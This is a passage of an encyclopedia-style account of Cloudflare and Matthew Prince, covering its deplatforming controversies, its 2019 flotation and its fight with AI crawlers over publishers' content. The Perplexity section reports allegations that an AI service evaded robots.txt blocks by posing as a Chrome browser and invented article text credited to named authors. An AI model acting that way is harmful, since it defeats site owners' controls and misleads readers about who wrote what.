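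The most detailed criticism came in Platformer's *How Cloudflare got Kiwi Farms wrong*. Cloudflare had made the forum faster, shielded it from attacks and hidden the name of its hosting company, so opponents could not press the host to act. Platformer accepted that infrastructure companies should usually stay out of such disputes, but argued that they should identify groups that organize harassment much earlier. It also pointed out that neutrality conveniently let Cloudflare serve the most customers and avoid political fights. In Platformer's view, dropping the two earlier sites had worked because it pushed them out of the mainstream. Neither Prince nor Platformer gave traffic figures that would show whether it had worked.

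The Kiwi Farms case also divided people who normally opposed such intervention. A writer in Techdirt's *An (Im)perfect Way Forward On Infrastructure Moderation?* still considered intervention dangerous, partly because most people cannot see it happening, but said that doing nothing about Kiwi Farms felt like "aiding and abetting".

Prince's argument for relying on legal process is strongest where courts and police can act in time, and the Kiwi Farms case showed that they sometimes cannot. His position is also in tension with Unspam's 2011 lawsuit, in which the company tried to hold banks responsible for a customer's conduct. But Unspam had asked a court to decide, whereas Prince objected in 2017 to having made the decision alone.

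### The flotation

Cloudflare announced its plans to go public on August 15, 2019, less than two weeks after Prince dropped 8chan. In its prospectus, the company listed controversial customers as a business risk. According to Fortune (2019), it said their activities had brought "significant adverse political, business, and reputational consequences". But dropping such customers could also lose business, as Cloudflare knew of potential customers who had stayed away because they objected to its passing judgment on sites.

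The company was growing quickly but losing money. Fortune (2019) reported from the filing that revenue for the first half of 2019 was $129 million, up from $87 million a year earlier, while the loss widened from $32 million to $37 million. Revenue had grown by 48%, and the loss had fallen from 37% to 29% of revenue. About 10% of the 1,000 largest American companies by revenue were paying customers. Prince held 16.6% of the shares before the sale, less than the investment firms New Enterprise Associates (20.4%) and Pelion (18.8%).

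The Class A shares that Cloudflare sold to the public carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten, according to the company's prospectus. If the two classes were equal in number, Class B would have about 91% of the votes. Companies often use this arrangement to keep control with founders and early investors.

On September 12, 2019, Cloudflare priced its initial public offering at $15 a share (Cloudflare, 2019). The company, whose code name for the sale was "Project Holloway", offered 35 million shares, worth $525 million before fees. The banks managing the sale could buy another 5.25 million, which would bring the total to about $604 million. Trading was due to begin the next day on the New York Stock Exchange.

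Soon after the Harvard contest, Prince predicted that Google would buy Cloudflare for $500 million within two and a half years, while Zatlyn thought it would go public in seven, according to Business Insider's *What started as a class project at Harvard just raised $110 million*. Cloudflare went public after ten years. By December 2026 it was worth $115 billion, according to *The man who keeps over 20% of the Internet running* (Martins, 2026). Prince gave much of the credit to a new-products team in Austin, which Dane Knecht, now the chief technology officer, had run for ten years. Without that team, he said, Cloudflare would be a network for delivering stored copies of websites "with some security features".

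## How Cloudflare's position drew Prince into the AI crawler dispute

As a reverse proxy, Cloudflare can see which crawlers visit its customers' sites and how often. Publishers therefore complained to Prince that AI companies' crawlers copied their pages but sent back few readers. One was Neil Vogel, head of Dotdash Meredith, which owns many American magazines and websites. Prince told Stratechery that he rolled his eyes and thought of publishers as "such Luddites", but Vogel and others told him to look at Cloudflare's own data.

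Prince concluded from the data that the business model of online publishing was failing. In October 2024 he hired Will Allen, a former Adobe executive, to develop tools for publishers, according to Digiday's *The accidental guardian*. Knecht, the chief technology officer, recalled that Prince had been talking about the problem for at least a year before he found a clear way to explain it, at a conference in Munich in January 2025.

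### Pages taken and visitors sent

Prince's main evidence is the crawl-to-referral ratio, the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch from websites for each visitor it sends them. He told Digiday in fall 2025 that Google's ratio had been two to one ten years earlier and was now 18 to one. He blamed AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results. The ratios for AI companies were much higher. The June figures below come from Daniliants' *Cloudflare's managed robots.txt and ad-aware AI bot blocking*, a summary of a Cloudflare post. The last column applies the fall ratios to an imaginary site from which each company fetches 360,000 pages.

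| Company | Ratio, June 2025 | Ratio, fall 2025 | Visitors sent for 360,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 14 | 18 | 20,000 |
| OpenAI | 1,700 | 1,500 | 240 |
| Anthropic | 73,000 | 40,000 | 9 |

At its old ratio of 2, Google would have sent the site 180,000 visitors.

The ratio of pages crawled to visitors sent does not measure how many readers a site has lost. It rises when a company fetches more pages, even if it sends as many visitors as before, and a company that crawls mainly to train its models may never have sent many. Anthropic's ratio fell by almost half in a few months, so any single figure is soon out of date. Clicks from phone apps often arrive without a record of where they came from, which makes the ratio too high for some AI companies.

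Click rates are better evidence of harm because they concern visits, which publishers sell to advertisers. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* (2026) cites a study in which Ahrefs, a search-data company, examined 300,000 search terms. In February 2026, Ahrefs found that top-ranking pages got 58% fewer clicks when an AI Overview appeared, compared with 34.5% fewer in its April 2025 study. This is a correlation, so it does not prove that AI Overviews caused the drop.

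### The argument for scarcity

Prince's argument starts with the bargain behind search. For 25 years, Google copied websites' pages and sent visitors in return, and the sites earned money from those visitors through advertising and subscriptions. In Prince's view, web content was therefore never free, because Google gave sites traffic in exchange.

Answer engines upset this bargain. Prince uses the term for AI services that answer a question directly instead of listing links, and he includes today's Google. He thinks they are better for most users most of the time, but someone who already has the answer has little reason to visit its source. This threatens publishers more than shops, because a person who asks an answer engine which camera to buy still has to buy it somewhere, but may never visit the site that reviewed it.

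Prince sees three possible outcomes if website visits no longer fund content. Journalists and researchers could lose their livelihoods, or a handful of AI companies could employ them directly, as the Medici family once paid for art and learning in Florence. He prefers a third outcome, in which AI companies share their revenue with the people whose work they use. His rough proposal was that each company pay $1 a year for every monthly user. He said this would raise about $10 billion, enough to replace all the web's advertising revenue outside closed platforms such as Facebook and TikTok.

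The sum looks too high. It requires ten billion users, more than the world's population. One person can count as a user of several services, but in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear put the number of people who regularly used generative AI in mid-2026 at 2.5 billion, so each would have to use four services on average.

The last step in Prince's argument is that publishers must be able to make their pages scarce by refusing AI companies, which will not pay for what they can take for free. His example was Reddit, which blocked crawlers aggressively and earned $120 million from Google and OpenAI in 2024. By his account, this was seven times what The New York Times got for a similar quantity of text. He said the gap exists because Reddit's discussions appear nowhere else, while an AI model can learn much the same facts from any of several newspapers.

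Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery and conducted the interview, objected that text can be copied without limit, so if 45% of publishers joined Prince's scheme, the other 55% could "just run the table". Prince answered that AI companies would struggle without the blocked content and would pay most for what was unique. Thompson also pointed out that spam was still a problem after Prince's years of work on it. Prince replied that it was a much smaller problem than it used to be. He had once thought Bill Gates was wrong to promise a solution within five years, but now believed the industry had largely found one.

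This works for Reddit or for the only newspaper in a small town, but it works poorly for national news, because Prince had just said that the big newspapers are nearly interchangeable to an AI model. If one leaves its report of an event open to AI crawlers, the others have little to sell. Most sites leave their pages open. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, reported that 17% of the sites on Cloudflare blocked AI training, although a major newspaper and a hobby page count equally in that figure.

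### The default block and pay per crawl

On July 1, 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI training crawlers by default on new domains, though owners could choose to allow them. Sites had long been able to ask crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may fetch. Crawlers can ignore that file, but Cloudflare can block their requests.

The company introduced pay per crawl on the same day, as a private test. It gave site owners an alternative to blocking a crawler or letting it in for nothing:

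1. The owner sets one price per page for the whole site and decides which crawlers must pay it.
2. A crawler requests a page and identifies itself with a cryptographic signature, so that an impostor cannot run up its bill.
3. If the request includes no offer to pay, Cloudflare refuses it with the web's standard code 402, "Payment Required", and states the price.
4. The crawler can repeat the request and accept the price. It can also save a step by stating the most it will pay in its first request.
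5. Cloudflare delivers the page, records the charge, collects the money from the crawler's operator and passes it on to the site.

At one cent a page, the imaginary site above would earn $3,600 from a crawler that paid for all 360,000 pages. The crawler's operator could also decide that the pages were not worth the price and decline to pay.

Publishers said the block had strengthened their bargaining position. The chief executive of The Atlantic told Digiday that Cloudflare had given publishers a lock for the door, though some AI companies could "still get in the windows". A year after the block began, Weiss and colleagues wrote for Cloudflare that control had created scarcity, which had in turn created a market. They counted more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but the count starts two years before the default block, so it doesn't show how many deals the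 block brought about. They also conceded that licensing was unlikely to replace all the income publishers had lost.

Charging for each fetch has a weakness, since an AI company can fetch a page once and use it in many answers. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced a plan to pay publishers when their content shapes an AI answer (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*).

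### Perplexity and the question of agents

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawler. Cloudflare's engineers set up new websites that no search engine listed and used robots.txt to tell all crawlers to keep out. When they asked Perplexity about the sites, it still described their contents. The engineers reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests came instead from software that posed as an ordinary Chrome browser and kept changing its IP address.

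Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from Browserbase, an outside company that runs automated browsers, for Perplexity's. It also argued that fetching a page when a user asks about it is different from crawling the web to build a collection. Cloudflare's test could not settle the second point, because its engineers' questions were themselves user requests. But if the disguised requests came from Perplexity, that distinction does not explain why it disguised them.

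In the Stratechery interview, Prince said that when Perplexity could not open an article, it got the headline and a short description from an advertising service, then made up the rest and presented it as the named author's work. "Forget copyright, that's fraud," he said. He illustrated this with an imaginary Stratechery article and did not name a real one.

Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, had called Cloudflare and Browserbase an "axis of evil" and said that AI agents should be legal. An agent is AI software that carries out tasks for a user, such as visiting websites. Prince said he was confused by the attack and suggested that Tan's investment in Perplexity might be part of the reason. Cloudflare later divided AI traffic into search, training and agents in *Your site, your rules* (2026). It said that from September 15, 2026, it would block training crawlers and agents by default on pages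 with advertisements, but only for new domains.

### Had bots just passed humans?

In June 2026, Prince wrote on X that bot traffic had passed human traffic "for the first time in the Internet's history", about a year and a half earlier than he had first expected. He attributed this to agents as well. FeedBagel's *Bot traffic surpasses human web traffic for first time, Cloudflare data shows* put the bots' share at 57.4%. The share varies slightly from day to day, and Hello Partner's *Bots have now surpassed human traffic online says Cloudflare CEO* (2026) put it at 57.2%.

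These figures are shares of the web page requests that Cloudflare handles, not of data volume or visitors. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* pointed out that they leave out video, email, games and mobile apps. A speaker quoted by IBM noted that a research agent may run about 20 searches for one question, so one person can account for many bot requests. Weiss and colleagues nevertheless wrote that more than half of all "traffic on the Internet" was now non-human.

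Davi Ottenheimer's security blog, flyingpenguin, accused Prince of cherry-picking the data to produce a historic first. Cloudflare's own figures support the charge. Its review of 2025 put humans at 43.5% of requests for web pages, so bots were already in the majority that year. The human share was less than one percentage point lower in June 2026, though agent traffic may well have grown quickly.

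In September Prince predicted that automated traffic could be 1,000 times human traffic within five years, according to *Bots now outnumber humans on the web* (Brady, 2026). In June 2026 there were about 1.35 bot requests for each human one, a ratio about 4% higher than in the 2025 review. To reach 1,000, the ratio would have to almost quadruple every year.

### Google's single crawler

Thompson asked why people objected to Perplexity's conduct when Google got away with something similar. A site could block OpenAI's crawler without affecting its place in Google's results. But Google used the same crawler, Googlebot, for both search and AI Overviews, so a publisher that blocked it would disappear from Google's search results. Holding smaller companies to a stricter standard would protect Google from competition.

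Prince agreed that "Google is the problem". He said Cloudflare had been careful to block only training and had not blocked search for anyone, including Perplexity. He offered Thompson a bet that within 12 months Google would let publishers opt out of AI Overviews. He expected Google to do this voluntarily, but added that several regulators would be happy to force it. Thompson hesitated and later said he probably agreed.

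Prince's prediction came true with a few days to spare. Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) reported that Google began testing an opt-out with some British website owners on June 3, 2026, and had made it available to all websites worldwide by August 31. Google acted less voluntarily than Prince had hoped, since Britain's Competition and Markets Authority issued a binding order for such controls on the day the test began. But the order covered only users in the United Kingdom, so Google's worldwide release went beyond it. Prince had also pushed for this kind of result in fall 2025, when he met the authority in London to argue that Google should completely separate its search and AI crawlers, which the opt-out does not do.

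A site that opts out gets no visitors from Google's AI features. *Search generative AI control*, Google's instructions to website owners, warns that content from other sites will still appear in those features and may resemble the excluded site's own. Thompson had raised the same objection.

The opt-out does not affect AI training, which was the subject of a separate dispute. In July 2026 Cloudflare threatened to apply the strictest rule a site had chosen to any crawler used for both search and training. From September 15, a site that blocked training would therefore have blocked Googlebot too. The software developer Simon Willison wondered whether Cloudflare had enough influence to make Google change its policy. The threat was risky for Cloudflare's own customers, because Google supplied about 88% of sites' referral visitors.

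Cloudflare settled for an arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Under a new setting, "Disallow AI Training", Cloudflare adds a request not to train on the site's content to its robots.txt file. The setting still lets in the three companies' crawlers for search but blocks other training crawlers, including those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Site owners who want certainty can choose "Block", which now also stops the three companies' crawlers and therefore removes the site from their search engines. Microsoft plans to start honoring the new request in early 2027.

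The weakness, as Rijo pointed out, is that Googlebot still collects the page, so the site must trust Google not to train on it. Google already let sites refuse some training through robots.txt, so the arrangement mostly makes refusing more convenient. It does add some accountability, because Cloudflare's *Say it once* requires companies with dual-purpose crawlers to show owners which pages they made available for training, to offer an opt-out from AI summaries, and to show publicly that refusing training does not harm a site's search results.

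### "We're not an editor"

Thompson ended the interview by challenging Prince to say whether he wanted power or not. Prince had long disclaimed power over what people could read, but was now using Cloudflare's power to change how content on the web was paid for.

Prince answered that Cloudflare had always used its power to stop attacks, but that judging whether content was good or bad made him nervous. He did not want Cloudflare to decide which articles deserved payment. "We're not an editor," he said. In his view, each AI company should use its own formula to rank content by how reputable and how new it was, and Cloudflare would supply the technology.

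The distinction is valid because a rule against training crawlers applies equally to a newspaper and an extremist forum. Cloudflare also published its conditions for dual-purpose crawlers before enforcing them, which it had not done for The Daily Stormer or 8chan. But Cloudflare still decides what counts as training, which companies qualify for an exception, and what happens on a new site whose owner never opens the settings.

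Cloudflare also has money at stake, although Prince often says it has "no dog in the fight". Nearly 80% of leading AI companies are its customers, as are many publishers, and if they trade through Cloudflare, it could earn something from every sale. When Thompson suggested that being the middleman might be very profitable, Prince said that others would compete for the role and that Cloudflare would "capture some of the value" if it added any. He expected large publishers to make their own deals with large AI companies, leaving Cloudflare to help smaller ones. Prince is also a publisher. He and his wife bought The Park Record, a local newspaper in Utah, in 2023, and he expects local news to become much more valuable to AI companies.

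Some publishers told Digiday they feared that Cloudflare would become another monopoly. An executive at the magazine publisher Condé Nast replied that Prince was acting on principle, not for quick commercial gain. Both could be right, since Prince could be sincere and still build a company that publishers depend on too much to leave.

### The encryption warning

Cloudflare's position also lets it learn of security flaws early. On December 1, 2026, Prince told Fortune that AI was likely to make mathematical discoveries that would force changes in encryption, which keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. Engineers had been preparing for quantum computers, which might one day break today's codes, but Prince thought historians might conclude that AI had been the real threat.

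The next day, American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some encryption now in use. The agencies urged operators of national security systems to move faster to newer methods, but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cloudflare joined Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others in a statement supporting the move. *‘This isn’t over’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Prince wrote on X, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal."

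Many readers accused Prince of spreading fear without giving details. Landymore (2026), in *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting” About the End of the Internet*, noted that Cloudflare's shares rose 15% the following day and that the company had offered the newer encryption since 2022. Before the alert, Prince had told Fortune that such results would need careful review and private sharing before publication, which is a reasonable ground for withholding the details. Cloudflare also moved its own deadline for completing the change from 2029 to 2027.
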